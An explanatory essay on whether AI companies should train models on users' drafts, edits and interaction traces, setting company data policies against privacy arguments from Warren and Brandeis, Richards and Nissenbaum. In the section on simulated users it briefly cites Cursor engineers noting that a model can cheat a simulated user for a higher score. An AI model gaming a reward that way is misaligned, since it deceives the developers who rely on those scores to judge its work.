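# Should AI models be trained on users' drafts, edits and interaction traces?

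## What drafts and interaction traces are, and who trains on them

People write emails, essays and software with products such as ChatGPT, Claude and GitHub Copilot, which are built on large language models, AI systems that produce text and code. People who use these products produce drafts and interaction traces. A *draft* is text or code that its author has not yet sent, published or otherwise released. (Programmers usually release code by "committing" it, which saves the change to the project's lasting history.) An *interaction trace* is the record of what a person did with a tool, including prompts, edits, deletions, accepted and rejected suggestions, follow-up messages and cursor movements. Several companies train their models on some of this material unless the user objects (an opt-out), and argue that this improves their products. Some critics oppose any training on unfinished work.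 Others would allow training only on data from people who agreed beforehand (an opt-in), or prefer techniques that improve a model without collecting anyone's text.

### One email and the records it leaves

Suppose an office worker, Ruth, has to ask her manager for fewer late shifts. She asks the AI assistant in her mail program to write a polite message. To explain the request, she pastes in a line from a clinic letter that names her diagnosis, then changes her mind and deletes it. The assistant's text ends with "Thank you so much for your understanding and flexibility." Ruth finds this grovelling, so she replaces it with "Can we talk on Thursday?" and sends the email.

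The software may hold much more than the message Ruth sent, because its parts record different things. A single product may record only some of what is in this table.

| Part of the product | What it can record | Would Ruth call it "what I sent"? |
|---|---|---|
| Keyboard or editor | Every keystroke, paste and deletion, including the diagnosis | Only the characters that survived |
| Autosave | Successive versions, one of which may contain the diagnosis | Only the last version |
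| Context gathering | Text around the cursor whenever the assistant runs, and perhaps the manager's earlier message below it | No |
| Prompt | Ruth's request for a polite message, plus whatever context the program attaches | No, since it went to the assistant and not to her manager |
| Record of suggestions | The assistant's paragraphs, which of them Ruth kept, and the closing line she replaced | Only the paragraphs she kept |
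| Mail server | The finished email | Yes |

The text an assistant gathers as context is easy to overlook. According to GitHub (2023), its coding assistant, Copilot, builds a prompt by searching all the files open in the programmer's editor for passages that match the code around the cursor and adding the matches. The programmer types none of this into a prompt box. A mail assistant that worked the same way could pick up the manager's words along with Ruth's, though the manager may not know that she uses an assistant.

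If the assistant read the window before Ruth deleted the line with the diagnosis, a copy left her computer, and her deletion changed only the version on her screen. In a chat window that sends nothing until the user presses Enter, the line might never have left her computer.

### Processing, storing, reviewing and training

A company can do four things with the text it receives, and discussions of privacy often fail to distinguish them. Processing means running the text through the model to produce an answer, which every assistant has to do. Storing means keeping a copy afterwards. Human review means that employees or contractors read some of the stored copies. Training means using the text, or the record of what the user did, to change a model. A company can promise not to train on Ruth's email and still store it and let a contractor read it.

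For example, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* sets different rules for chats with its assistant Gemini depending on whether a setting called Keep Activity is on. When it is off, Gemini still uses the last 24 hours of a chat as context, and Google stores the chat for 72 hours. Human reviewers may still see it for safety and security. Google does not train its AI models on the chat unless the user submits feedback, in which case Google may take the last 24 hours of chats and any files in them. When Keep Activity is on, Google saves chats for 18 months by default and uses them to train generative models. Human reviewers read some of these chats, and Google keeps those for up to three years, detached from the user's account, even if the user deletes the history. Whether the setting is on or off, Google may anonymize chats and use the resulting data to improve its services.

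Companies can also store far more data than their tools need to process. In July 2026 a security researcher found that Grok Build, a coding tool from SpaceX's AI arm SpaceXAI, was uploading far more of customers' code repositories (folders holding a project's files and their history) than its tasks required, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026). Willison (2026) relayed one user's report that the tool, run in a home directory, had uploaded login keys, a password database, documents and photos. The company said its early test version had retained data by default, except for customers with a zero-retention agreement. It switched that default off and promised to delete everything uploaded until then. Deletion could not undo the exposure, whether or not anyone had trained a model on the files, and Axios noted that developers might have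 to replace any passwords and keys in them.

Other products are designed to keep little of the text they process. According to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, when the code editor is in "Privacy Mode", the company does not train on customer data and its model suppliers have agreed not to store it. Prompts that set off an abuse detector are an exception. Even in this mode, a user who lets Cursor index a project uploads the code in small chunks. Cursor turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that lets software find related passages, and discards the readable text, but it may keep the embeddings and the file names.

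Google has changed course most visibly on human review. In October 2023 it said that reviewers would not see content from Gmail, Docs and Drive when users connected those services to its assistant. *Der Nachtrag in Klammern* (2026), a post on a German technology blog, documents a note that Google added beneath that statement on 16 October 2026. Google may now train generative models on data from connected services, and people may review that data "in limited circumstances". The data they see includes summaries and excerpts of the relevant emails and files. For a short email like Ruth's, Google warns, "the summary may just be the email or file".

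Google also says that Gemini does not learn directly from a user's inbox, as Hively (2026) reports in *Gemini could be poking through your emails*. The two positions are compatible because the model does not train on the whole mailbox, but an excerpt that enters a conversation can become training data along with the rest of that conversation. It is uncertain how long this will last in Europe. On 4 December 2026, Ireland's privacy regulator, the Data Protection Commission, announced in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) that several companies, which it did not name, had given up plans to train on private communications accessed through AI agents.

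### How a model learns from an edit

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers. Given a stretch of text, it computes how likely each possible next piece of a word is. During training, software feeds the model a passage, compares the model's predictions with the pieces that actually follow, and shifts the numbers slightly so that the actual pieces become more likely. For a passage made of pieces $x_1, \ldots, x_T$, the quantity that training pushes down is

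$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1}),$$

which grows when the model gives a low probability to what the writer really wrote. If a company trained on Ruth's email, the model would become very slightly more inclined to follow "Can we talk on" with "Thursday".

Developers first train a model on enormous collections of text. *Fine-tuning* trains the existing model further on a smaller, more specific set, such as conversations with an assistant. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces answers, and software adjusts it towards those with higher scores, called rewards.

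Ruth's session could provide training data for all of these methods. A model could be trained to imitate her finished email. The closing line provides a comparison between an ending she rejected and one she preferred for the same message. A company calculating a reward could count the paragraphs she left alone as successes. Ruth never rated the model's output, so the company would be inferring her judgement from her behaviour. This is called *implicit feedback*, in contrast to a click on a thumbs-up button. The inference can be wrong. Ruth removed the diagnosis because it was private, but a log of deletions would look the same if she had removed it because it was badly phrased.

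It also matters which model is trained. JetBrains, which makes programs for writing code, collects what it calls behavioural data to train small models that control its features, including when they switch on. JetBrains' *Product Data Collection and Usage Notice* rules out using this data for models that generate code or text, and the data contains no source code. The writing assistant Grammarly similarly separates content from statistics. Even when users have turned training off, Grammarly may collect and train on counts of words written, mistakes made and types of suggestion accepted. Such a count could include Ruth's rejected closing line without including any text from her email. A model trained on counts has none of her sentences to repeat, so this is much less intrusive than training a text generator on the message.

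### What each company documents

Makers of coding tools are the most explicit about edits. Since 24 April 2026 GitHub has trained on what it calls interaction data from individual Copilot users who have not opted out. Its list has seven entries:

- outputs that the user accepted or modified
- inputs sent to Copilot, including the code snippets shown to the model
- code around the cursor
- comments and documentation that the user writes
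- file names, repository structure and navigation patterns
- interactions with features such as chat and inline suggestions
- thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings

A modified output is an edit, and code around the cursor is very often a draft. GitHub adds that it does not train on private repositories "at rest", meaning code stored on its servers. That promise does not cover the code, often unfinished, that Copilot processes while somebody works in a private repository. For example, a programmer might type a database password into a file, get a suggestion from Copilot for the next line, and remove the password before committing. The stored repository would never contain the password, but the interaction data might. GitHub does apply filters meant to detect and remove sensitive data, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service*.

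GitHub may share this data with its affiliates, including its owner Microsoft, and a user's opt-out applies to them too. Opting out stops future collection, and a user can separately ask GitHub to delete data it already holds.

JetBrains is the most explicit in naming draft data. Its category of "detailed code-related data" includes edit history, the commands a programmer runs, and the full text of everything the editor sends to a language model and receives back. After users objected, the company postponed the planned start of collection from an earlier release to version 2025.3.1 of its programs. JetBrains announced the plan in *Better AI Depends on Better Data* (2025), where it promised that "no sensitive or personal information is shared". Its July 2026 notice warns that the data "may contain personal, business, or project-specific information". The second description is more plausible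 because an edit history contains whatever the programmer typed. When somebody opts out, data already collected stays on the servers until its one-year retention period ends and can still be used for training during that time, according to JetBrains' *Product Data Collection FAQ*. Models already trained on it remain in use.

SpaceX acquired Cursor in August 2026 and has since renamed it Grok Build, which is also the name of the tool behind the July uploads (AlternativeTo, *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build*, 2026). If users turn Privacy Mode off, Cursor's terms let the company store and train on "codebase data, prompts, editor actions, code snippets" and other code data. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes in company policies, compared the June terms with those of 15 July and found new wording about outside suppliers but no change to the training clause. Both versions predate the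 acquisition. Zed, a smaller rival, by contrast promises in its terms that neither it nor its AI suppliers will train on customer data unless the customer opts in.

Among writing tools, Grammarly has the broadest wording. Its training control covers whatever a user "inputs" into any application or website where Grammarly is active, and the wording does not require the user to send the text. Read literally, it covers Ruth's diagnosis as soon as she pastes it. Grammarly does not explain whether it keeps text that a user deletes seconds later. The privacy policy is now under the name Superhuman. According to ConductAtlas, it lets users decide whether the company trains on their content, but the company may also train its models on other information it collects.

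The large chatbot companies describe their training data in terms of conversations. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) applies to new or resumed chats and coding sessions, and it excludes deleted conversations from future training. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* covers content from ChatGPT and the company's coding agent, Codex, and the opt-outs it describes apply to new conversations. Codex has a separate control for training on "full environments", which changing the ChatGPT settings does not affect.

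Suppose Ruth had worked in one of these chat windows, submitted the diagnosis and then written, "Leave out the health part." The diagnosis she wanted to keep private would stay in the conversation, and a company with permission to train on that conversation may use it. If she then copied the answer into her mail program and changed the closing line there, the chatbot company could not see the correction, which might have taught the model something. At OpenAI, a thumbs-down on the closing line can make the entire conversation available for training, even if the user has opted out.

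The following table gives the plans and retention periods in the companies' own explanations of training.

| Product | Individual users | Organisations | How long the company keeps the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | Free, Pro and Pro+: trains unless the user opts out | Business and Enterprise: no training | No period given |
| Anthropic: Claude, Claude Code | Free, Pro and Max: each user has to choose | Work, Government, Education and API (access for developers): outside these terms | Five years if the user allows training, 30 days if not |
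| OpenAI: ChatGPT, Codex | Trains unless the user opts out | Business, Enterprise and API: only after an opt-in | No period given |
| Google Gemini | Trains when Keep Activity is on | Work and school accounts may have other terms | 18 months by default, 72 hours with the setting off, up to three years after human review |
| Grammarly | Free, Premium and single-user Pro: on by default | Off for education and for plans bought through the sales team; on at first for teams that buy on the website | No period given |
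| Cursor (now Grok Build) | Trains when Privacy Mode is off | No separate rule given | No period given for training data |
| JetBrains | Non-commercial licences: on by default; commercial licences: only with consent | Off unless an administrator allows it | One year |

JetBrains, Cursor and GitHub all document training on some record of edits, and Grammarly's wording is broad enough to include unsent text. All four descriptions are incomplete. Cursor does not define "editor actions", which could mean accepted suggestions or every movement of the cursor. GitHub lists interactions with inline suggestions, which probably include rejected suggestions, but the company does not say so.

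Anthropic and OpenAI do not mention text that a user types into the prompt box and deletes before submitting. Nor do they specify whether the changes a programmer makes by hand between requests to Claude Code or Codex count as part of the session. Users therefore cannot tell from the terms whether either company collects such material, though these omissions are not evidence that they do. Google lists "the prompts you submit or speak", which suggests that unsubmitted text is excluded, but it also lists "interaction logs" without describing their contents. Its Gemini notice applies to a fixed set of places, including the Gemini website and mobile apps, Chrome, Maps and Google Messages. Gmail's compose window is not one of them, so the notice does not show what happens to a line that Ruth pastes there and deletes.

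## The case for training by default, with a right to opt out

Supporters of training by default argue that a company may train on drafts and interaction traces as long as it tells users and lets them refuse. Mario Rodriguez, GitHub's chief product officer, made this case when he announced the company's policy, which lets users opt out without losing any features. The first Copilot models learned from public code and samples written by hand. GitHub then added data from Microsoft employees, and programmers accepted more of Copilot's suggestions in several languages. Rodriguez expects data from the wider public to improve Copilot on more kinds of work, and argues that the future of AI-assisted programming "depends on real-world interaction data from developers like you".

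Anthropic gave similar reasons in 2025, saying that training on chats and coding sessions would make future Claude models better at coding, analysis and reasoning, and would help the company detect scams and abuse. Anthropic requires each user to choose, so it relies less than GitHub does on treating silence as consent, but its reasons would also support training by default.

Some academic researchers also think companies waste what users tell them. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) call discarding conversations "a significant missed opportunity". In one of their examples, a user asks for a YES or NO, gets a full sentence, and complains. Once shown the complaint, the same model can identify which of its words were unwanted, and training can make those words less likely next time.

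Of these five arguments, the ones about simulated users, users' stake in their work, volunteers and misuse depend mostly on facts that experiments could settle. The argument from shared benefit also depends on a view of what is fair.

### Simulated users are a poor substitute

A company could avoid collecting anyone's data by having a second model play the user. Supporters of the default answer:

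1. An assistant has to work with people who are vague, change their minds and lose patience.
2. Simulated users do not behave enough like them.
3. So a company that wants a good assistant has to train it on what real users do.

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues make this case for Composer, the coding model they develop at Cursor, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. They find a programmer's computer much easier to simulate than the programmer, and say that simulating a person introduces errors. They add that a model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users with work to finish are "less forgiving".

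In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how far simulated users fall short of real ones. They had 451 people play the customers in a test where an AI customer-service agent handles flight bookings and shop orders. They then scored 31 simulators on how closely each matched these people in behaviour, success with the agent and ratings of it. The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, compared with 92.7 when separate groups of people were scored against one another. The simulators were too cooperative, gave too much information at the start, and seldom pushed back when the agent made a mistake. More capable models were not reliably better at playing users, so general progress in AI may not close the gap.

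Still, an imperfect simulator may be good enough. Jackson and colleagues concede that training in simulated coding environments "has worked very well". *SimulatorArena* (2025) concludes that simulated users can be an effective and cheap substitute for people when developers evaluate assistants. In *UserRL* (2025), models trained with simulated users also did well with real users in some tests.

Supporters can reply that the better user simulators are trained on data from real people. *MIMESIS* (2026) describes one trained on human conversations and on users' accounts of why they sent their messages. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports that simulated users learned from real histories prepared assistants better than a fixed description of a user did.

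This reply is convincing about real people, but it does not justify training by default. Zhou and colleagues recruited their participants through a crowd-work site. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained on 14,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats that people agreed to share in return for free access to a chatbot. Supporters therefore have to show that volunteers would provide too little data, or the wrong kind.

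Cursor's engineers have a reason to want a lot of interaction data. Their signal is noisy, each update uses billions of tokens (pieces of text), and the reactions they train on should come from people using the current version of the model. Volunteers using that version could provide those reactions, but an archive of old chats could not. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Cursor's suggestion model handles over 400 million requests a day. If one request in a hundred came from a volunteer, Cursor would still have over four million a day to learn from, though its engineers do not report whether that would be enough.

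### Users have a stake in their own work

Companies have traditionally paid people to rate or rank a model's answers. The second argument compares these raters with users:

1. Somebody who corrects a text for their own use will suffer if it is wrong.
2. A paid rater will never use the text.
3. People judge more carefully when they have to live with the result.
4. So users' corrections are better training data than paid ratings.

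In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), Jin, Xu and colleagues at Meta and Johns Hopkins University object that paid annotators judge answers in "unnatural scenarios" and that the supply of their ratings grows only with the budget, while users' feedback grows with use. When the researchers had a model sort the messages in WildChat, 26.5% were second attempts at a request that included some feedback, rising to 83% after the fifth turn of a conversation. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) makes the same point about edits to text and code, which writing and coding assistants already log.

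But even a careful correction can teach a model a bad habit. Ruth ended her email with "Can we talk on Thursday?" because she knew something about Thursday that the assistant did not. A model trained to imitate her email would learn to propose a day without having a reason to choose it.

In medicine this could be dangerous. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) studied 30,000 notes that an AI product had drafted from doctors' conversations with patients. It estimates that in more than 45% of the notes clinicians edited, they added information the model had no access to. A doctor might add a recent lab result, and a model trained on the corrected note may learn to make up lab results. The researchers tested this with simulated edits to hospital summaries, because real edits are not public. Training on all the edits brought the summaries closer to what clinicians write but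 also increased unsupported content.

Supporters' best reply also comes from Jeong and colleagues, who removed edits that the model's input did not support and edits that reflected personal style. They kept much of the improvement and largely avoided the inventions. So a stake in the result makes users' edits informative, but a company has to filter them. Filtering weakens privacy, because nobody can check whether an edit was supported without keeping the material the model was given. In Ruth's case, that could include the line from her clinic letter.

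None of this compares users with paid experts who have the same documents and enough time. Premise 3 is plausible, but supporters still need that comparison.

### Volunteers are few and unusual

If real users are needed, why not simply ask them?

1. Few people will opt in.
2. Those who do will differ from everyone else.
3. A model trained on their data will serve everyone else less well.
4. So a company that wants a model for everyone should include people unless they object.

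Even critics of GitHub accept that few users would opt in. *GitHub to use Copilot interaction data for training by default* (Sawers, 2026) quotes one who asked who would opt into sharing code and answered, "Absolutely nobody." The developers of Google's programming language Go initially rejected an opt-in for collecting usage statistics because they expected too few people to join for the data to be of much value (Slashdot, *Google's Go May Add Telemetry That's On By Default*), though they later adopted one.

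The best numbers on how defaults affect participation come from medical research. *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures* (de Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 15 studies that reused patients' records. One study tested both procedures with Australian parents when asking to link their children's vaccination and hospital records. Participation was 21% under opt-in and 95.6% under opt-out. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about three in four parents would have gone along with either default. Across the opt-in studies, people who agreed were more likely to be male, well educated and well off.

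Requiring people to opt in can distort results. In a survey of Australian primary schools, *Active (Opt-In) Consent Underestimates Mean BMI-z and the Prevalence of Overweight* found that excess weight appeared less common under opt-in consent than under opt-out consent, because the children who took part under opt-in were healthier.

However, opt-in studies can have high participation. The average consent rate in those that de Man and colleagues reviewed was 84%, so participation depends a lot on who asks and for what. It is also unclear how much the bias matters for a language model. A survey underestimates obesity if heavier children don't take part, but a coding assistant may learn well from programmers who are richer than average. Volunteers may even provide more varied data. Jin and colleagues found that requests in WildChat, whose users volunteered, were more varied than those in two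 widely used sets of paid ratings, though only slightly more than in one of them.

The default sample is unrepresentative too. GitHub leaves out business customers and, according to ITPro's *Four things you need to know about GitHub's AI model training policy*, students and teachers. The problem is bigger for JetBrains, which wants real-world data because models trained on public code do badly in complex professional projects. Its default covers only people with free licences for study, hobbies and open-source work, so it has to ask permission to collect the professional code it says it lacks.

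Critics also think a low opt-in rate might accurately reflect what users want. The privacy group noyb commissioned a survey of 1,000 Meta users in Europe, and only 7% did not mind the company using their data for AI, according to DecisionMarketing's *Only 7% of Meta users agree with AI data grab policy*. Supporters can point out that over a quarter had never heard of the plan, and that people often ignore requests they would have accepted. That is a fair point about people who never considered the question, but it doesn't address the objections of those who did.

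### Real conversations help to detect misuse

Anthropic told users that their data would make its detection systems more accurate and "less likely to flag harmless conversations". It did not explain why volunteers' data would be insufficient. A fuller version of the argument might be:

1. To recognise scams and abuse, a detector needs examples of them, and of innocent conversations that look similar.
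2. Scammers will not volunteer their conversations, and volunteers will provide too few of the innocent ones.
3. So the company should collect conversations by default.

But a scammer can opt out as easily as anyone else. Anthropic's privacy policy also allows it to use conversations flagged for safety review even if the user has opted out, according to ConductAtlas. It can therefore study much of the suspected abuse without training on everyone's conversations by default.

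Flagged conversations, though, include only what the current detector catches. A wider collection would include scams it missed, at least from scammers who had not opted out. It would also include more of the innocent conversations, such as a nurse's questions about overdoses, that a detector has to learn not to flag.

This reply justifies training a detector, which only has to label a conversation, but not a model that writes text for other people. A company could offer separate settings for the two, but Anthropic's notice covers both with one choice and gives no figures for how much users' data improves detection. As things stand, the argument supports a narrower default than the one companies want.

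### Everyone benefits, so everyone may be asked to contribute

GitHub and Anthropic both promise better models for all users. That promise suggests an argument about fairness:

1. Training on users' data improves the product for everyone who uses it.
2. People who benefit from a shared effort may fairly be asked to contribute, if contributing costs them little.
3. Leaving a setting on costs little, and anyone who disagrees can turn it off.
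4. So a company may include everyone at the start.

The first premise is a factual claim that measured gains can help test. The third depends partly on how often private text leaks. But someone could accept both and still reject the second because Copilot, unlike a village well, is a commercial product. GitHub's owners profit from the improvement, and many of the users included by default already pay for a Pro or Pro+ plan. A user's contribution may also contain the words of people who never chose to use the product, like the message from Ruth's manager below her draft.

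A supporter can answer that users of a free product owe something in return, and that their data is a reasonable thing to ask for. JetBrains follows this reasoning fairly closely. It turns collection on by default only for free non-commercial licences, and calls the arrangement "a fair deal". GitHub applies the same default to free and paying individuals, so it cannot defend that default as a fair exchange for a free service. It has to rely on the broader idea that everyone who benefits should contribute.

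The idea that users have a duty to contribute their data fits badly with the exemption for organisations. If models improve for all users, large companies will benefit while their own data stays out of training. A duty that falls on someone with a free account, but not on a bank with ten thousand licences, needs further justification.

### What the exemption of business customers shows

GitHub, Anthropic and OpenAI all promise in their terms not to train on organisations' data by default. Organisations have lawyers who read the terms and enough money to take their business elsewhere. Critics argue that individuals would want the same protection if they too understood the terms and could negotiate.

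The offers that companies make to organisations support this, as data owners who can bargain evidently get something in return. OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs* offers some organisations free use of the company's models in exchange for their data, up to a million tokens a day on larger models and ten million on smaller ones. JetBrains has offered free licences to selected companies willing to share data. Anthropic keeps data from organisations that join its scheme for up to two years, according to its *About the Development Partner Program*, instead of the five years for individuals.

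But organisations have reasons to refuse that many individuals, such as hobby programmers, don't. A hospital's files are about its patients, and a law firm's are about its clients. OpenAI requires organisations that share data to confirm that they have the necessary permissions, and tells them to leave out anything confidential. JetBrains acknowledges that some companies cannot take part "for legal reasons". A firm with such duties might decline even if it thought training was harmless and useful.

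The critics' inference has a second weakness. Organisations are excluded from training by default, so their absence may show only that nobody changed the setting. Critics who say that an individual's silence is not agreement cannot treat an organisation's silence as refusal. Some organisations opt in, and Anthropic writes that many "want to contribute", although it does not say how many have joined. The share of organisations that accept when a company asks them directly, without offering payment, would be much better evidence than the exemption.

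So the exemption does not prove that informed individuals would refuse, but it is too narrow, because people also handle confidential material on personal accounts. A freelance programmer may use a personal Copilot plan to work on a client's code. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* bars staff from using personal plans on the university's code unless they turn training off and get written approval first. If businesses are exempt because they hold other people's secrets, the same reason applies to the freelancer, whose plan GitHub includes in training by default.

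## The case against training on unfinished work

A freelancer's client can object to training on the freelancer's code because it contains the client's secrets. Some critics also object to training on drafts that contain nobody's secrets. They argue that someone who sends an email or publishes an essay has decided what it says and who may read it, while the writer of a draft has decided neither and may still throw it away. They therefore consider a draft different in kind from a finished text, and think companies should not train on drafts even if the companies would learn something useful.

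Journalists have practical reasons to agree. Anika Collier Navaroli, a media lawyer who teaches at Columbia Journalism School, writes in Columbia Journalism Review's *Should AI Write My Headline?* (2026) that she is wary of giving chatbots her unpublished work. She says this exposes reporters to legal and security risks, and that nobody outside an AI company knows what happens to a draft after they submit it. The more general arguments come from older writing about newspapers, stolen manuscripts and surveillance. Critics have to extend these arguments to language models, and some of them apply better than others.

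### The right to decide whether to publish

Warren and Brandeis (1890), in *The Right to Privacy*, wanted a legal remedy against newspapers that printed gossip about private people. They found a basis for one in judge-made common law, which already let writers stop others from publishing their letters and diaries. They inferred from this that each person has a right to decide how far to share their thoughts and feelings.

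The common-law right protected a "botch or daub" as fully as a masterpiece. It was separate from copyright, which at the time secured the profits of publishing. The common-law right let an author prevent publication altogether, and ended once the author published.

The common-law right to keep work unpublished protected more than the exact words. If a man noted in his diary that he had not dined with his wife, nobody could publish that fact in any words. A court barred others from publishing even a description of etchings that Queen Victoria and Prince Albert had made for their own pleasure. Warren and Brandeis concluded that the judges were protecting an "inviolate personality" rather than property.

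Suppose Ruth is drafting an email to her manager and types "If nothing changes, I'll be gone by spring." She changes her mind and deletes the sentence. Under the right to privacy that Warren and Brandeis described, she could stop anyone from publishing the sentence or the fact that she had thought of resigning.

But they would protect the email Ruth did send just as firmly. They argue that someone who sends a letter gives away the paper but keeps the right to prevent publication, and loses that right only by publishing the letter to the world. Critics who rely on them must therefore defend private messages as well as drafts, which is closer to the commitment that Ireland's privacy regulator obtained from several companies.

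Nearly a century later, the US Supreme Court considered a similar question about a stolen manuscript. Former President Gerald Ford had almost finished his memoirs, and *Time* had agreed to pay $25,000 to print an excerpt before the book came out. *The Nation* obtained the manuscript and ran a 2,250-word article that included at least 300 of Ford's own words. *Time* cancelled its excerpt and refused to pay the second half of the fee. *The Nation* claimed fair use, the rule in American copyright law that permits some copying without permission.

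In *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a fair use defence. It called the period in which an author begins, prepares and polishes a work "crucial", and held that the author's control over the work's first public appearance will ordinarily outweigh a claim of fair use. The court also linked this control to free speech, which includes the freedom not to speak.

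An older case that Warren and Brandeis discuss is closer to the situation of someone using an AI assistant. In 1825 a surgeon named Abernethy asked a court to stop *The Lancet* from printing lectures he had given to students. The judge, Lord Eldon, doubted that anyone could own lectures that existed only in speech. He stopped publication anyway, as a breach of confidence, because the students could take notes for their own information but could not publish them for profit. Ruth also gives her text to an assistant for a limited purpose, and a company that trains on it uses it for another. But Eldon was preventing publication, and training does not publish anything.

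### What a deletion reveals

The argument from deletion applies even if the deleted text is never published. People often delete a sentence because they have decided not to say it. A record of deletions therefore shows what the writer chose to withhold, which is part of why it is useful for training. A model trained on Ruth's email both with and without the threat can learn that people who ask for a favour tend to leave threats out. The company has to store the threat to benefit from her decision not to send it.

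This argument applies only to the writer's own words. When Ruth replaced the assistant's grovelling last line, she wasn't withholding anything she had written, so a record of rejected suggestions is much less troubling. How the company uses deleted text also matters. If it treats Ruth's deleted threat as an example of what not to write, the model becomes less likely to produce that sentence. This eases the concern somewhat, but the company still has to store and process the threat.

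Figures from Facebook suggest that people hold back a lot of what they write. In *Self-Censorship on Facebook*, Das and Kramer (2013) studied 3.9 million users over 17 days in July 2012. These users came from a random sample of about five million English speakers in the United States and Britain. Software on the page monitored the boxes for new posts and comments. If somebody typed at least five characters and did not share the text within ten minutes, they counted it as self-censored.

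By this measure, 71% of users held something back at least once. They abandoned 33% of posts and 13% of comments. The rate was highest for posts to groups, at 38%, compared with 25% for posts on a friend's timeline. Das and Kramer think people hold back more when they cannot easily picture their audience or doubt that a particular group will find the post relevant.

The researchers did not collect the abandoned text. The user's browser sent Facebook only a record of whether the person had entered something, so the study cannot show whether the text was a confession or a dull joke, or whether the person changed their mind or was interrupted. Text that somebody posted after eleven minutes still counted as withheld, and Das and Kramer expect these false positives inflated their figures. But they missed everything people cut from posts they went on to share, which is the kind of deletion Ruth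 made.

Das and Kramer cite a diary study of 18 Facebook users to explain why people hold back posts. Participants did not want to start arguments, offend or bore people, or post something at odds with how they presented themselves. Some found posting inconvenient. They might have shared up to half of what they held back if they could easily have chosen who would see each post.

People often withhold words from a particular person. Ruth deleted her threat to hide it from her manager, and it does not follow that she would mind a computer processing it. Critics can answer that she never thought of the software company as a reader, so her deletion does not give it permission either. Both points are right, because the deletion mainly shows what she wanted to keep from her manager and is only weak evidence of what she would allow anyone else to do.

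### Room to think before speaking

Neil Richards, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, argues in *Intellectual Privacy* (2008) that people need freedom to develop ideas in private if they are to have anything interesting to say in public. This is a reason to protect drafts whatever they contain. His book of the same name (2015) extends the protection to thinking, reading and talking to confidants before ideas are ready for an audience. Someone who tries out an argument on an AI assistant is using it as this kind of confidant.

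When privacy and free speech truly conflict, Richards thinks speech should almost always win. He worries less about gossip than about companies and governments monitoring what people read and think. Brandeis moved toward a similar view. *The Puzzle of Brandeis, Privacy, and Speech* (Richards, 2010) traces how Brandeis changed his mind about the kind of privacy he had defended in 1890 and came to value privacy as a condition for new ideas.

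If Richards is right, people who know they are being watched should explore fewer ideas. Researchers call this a chilling effect. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, looked for one by comparing traffic to 48 terrorism-related Wikipedia articles before and after June 2013, when newspapers revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Traffic fell immediately, and the longer-term trend also worsened. In Penney's later survey of American internet users, *Internet Surveillance, Regulation, and Chilling Effects Online* (2017), most respondents said that government surveillance would make them less likely to speak or write about certain topics online.

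These findings are only indirect evidence about writing tools. A company that trains on Ruth's email cannot arrest her, as a government could. Wikipedia's readers had seen the headlines, but many people may not know that their writing assistant trains on what they type, and the practice cannot inhibit people who don't know about it. The survey measured what people expected to do, which may differ from what they would do.

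The effect could also be stronger for drafts, because a draft can reveal much more than a visit to an encyclopedia, and an employee may fear an employer more than the state. Researchers could test this by giving people the same writing assistant, telling a random half that the company trains on their drafts, and comparing what they write. Without such results, a chilling effect from training on drafts is plausible but unproven.

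### Applying contextual integrity to a deleted sentence

Helen Nissenbaum, who teaches information science at Cornell Tech, has a theory of privacy called contextual integrity, which covers any movement of personal information, whether or not anyone publishes it. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) explains that privacy means information flows in ways that suit the social context, not that it stays secret. A patient loses no privacy by describing a symptom to a doctor, but the doctor would violate the norms of health care by telling the patient's employer.

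A description of such a norm must specify whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type it is, and the condition under which it may be shared. Nissenbaum calls this condition the transmission principle. Consent and confidentiality are two examples.

Her test for new practices has nine steps, for which Kumar, Zimmer and Vitak (2024), in *A Roadmap for Applying the Contextual Integrity Framework in Qualitative Privacy Research*, provide guiding questions. Suppose Ruth's mail assistant read her threat to resign before she deleted it, and the company trains on its copy unless she has opted out. The test might then go as follows:

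1. Describe the practice as a flow of information. The sentence passes from Ruth's screen to the company, which stores it and later trains a model on it.
2. Identify the information, its purpose and the social context. The sentence concerns Ruth's plans to leave her job. She is negotiating her hours, so the context is employment. The company wants to improve its product.
3. Identify the people and organisations involved. The information is about Ruth. Her mail program sends it and the software company receives it.
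4. Find the transmission principle. An email normally reaches a reader because the writer sends it. This sentence reached the company because the assistant was running, and the company may train on it because Ruth did not object.
5. Compare the flow with established norms. People expect to be able to cross out a sentence without anyone else using it. If they show a draft to a colleague for advice, they expect the colleague to use it only for that.
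6. Make a first judgement. Training departs from these norms, so it counts as a violation unless something justifies it.
7. Consider freedom, power and fairness. Ruth loses some control over her words, and the company gains from material that she may not know it has. Other users may get a better assistant.
8. Ask whether this helps or harms the purposes of the context. Negotiations at work may go better if people can write an angry version and then send a calm one. Fear of storage could discourage the angry version, though an assistant trained on such drafts might help people write the calm one.
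9. Make a recommendation. The company may process the sentence to help with the email, but should not train on it unless Ruth agrees.

Telling Ruth about the practice and letting her opt out would not pass this test on its own, because Nissenbaum judges the flow of information itself as well as the procedure.

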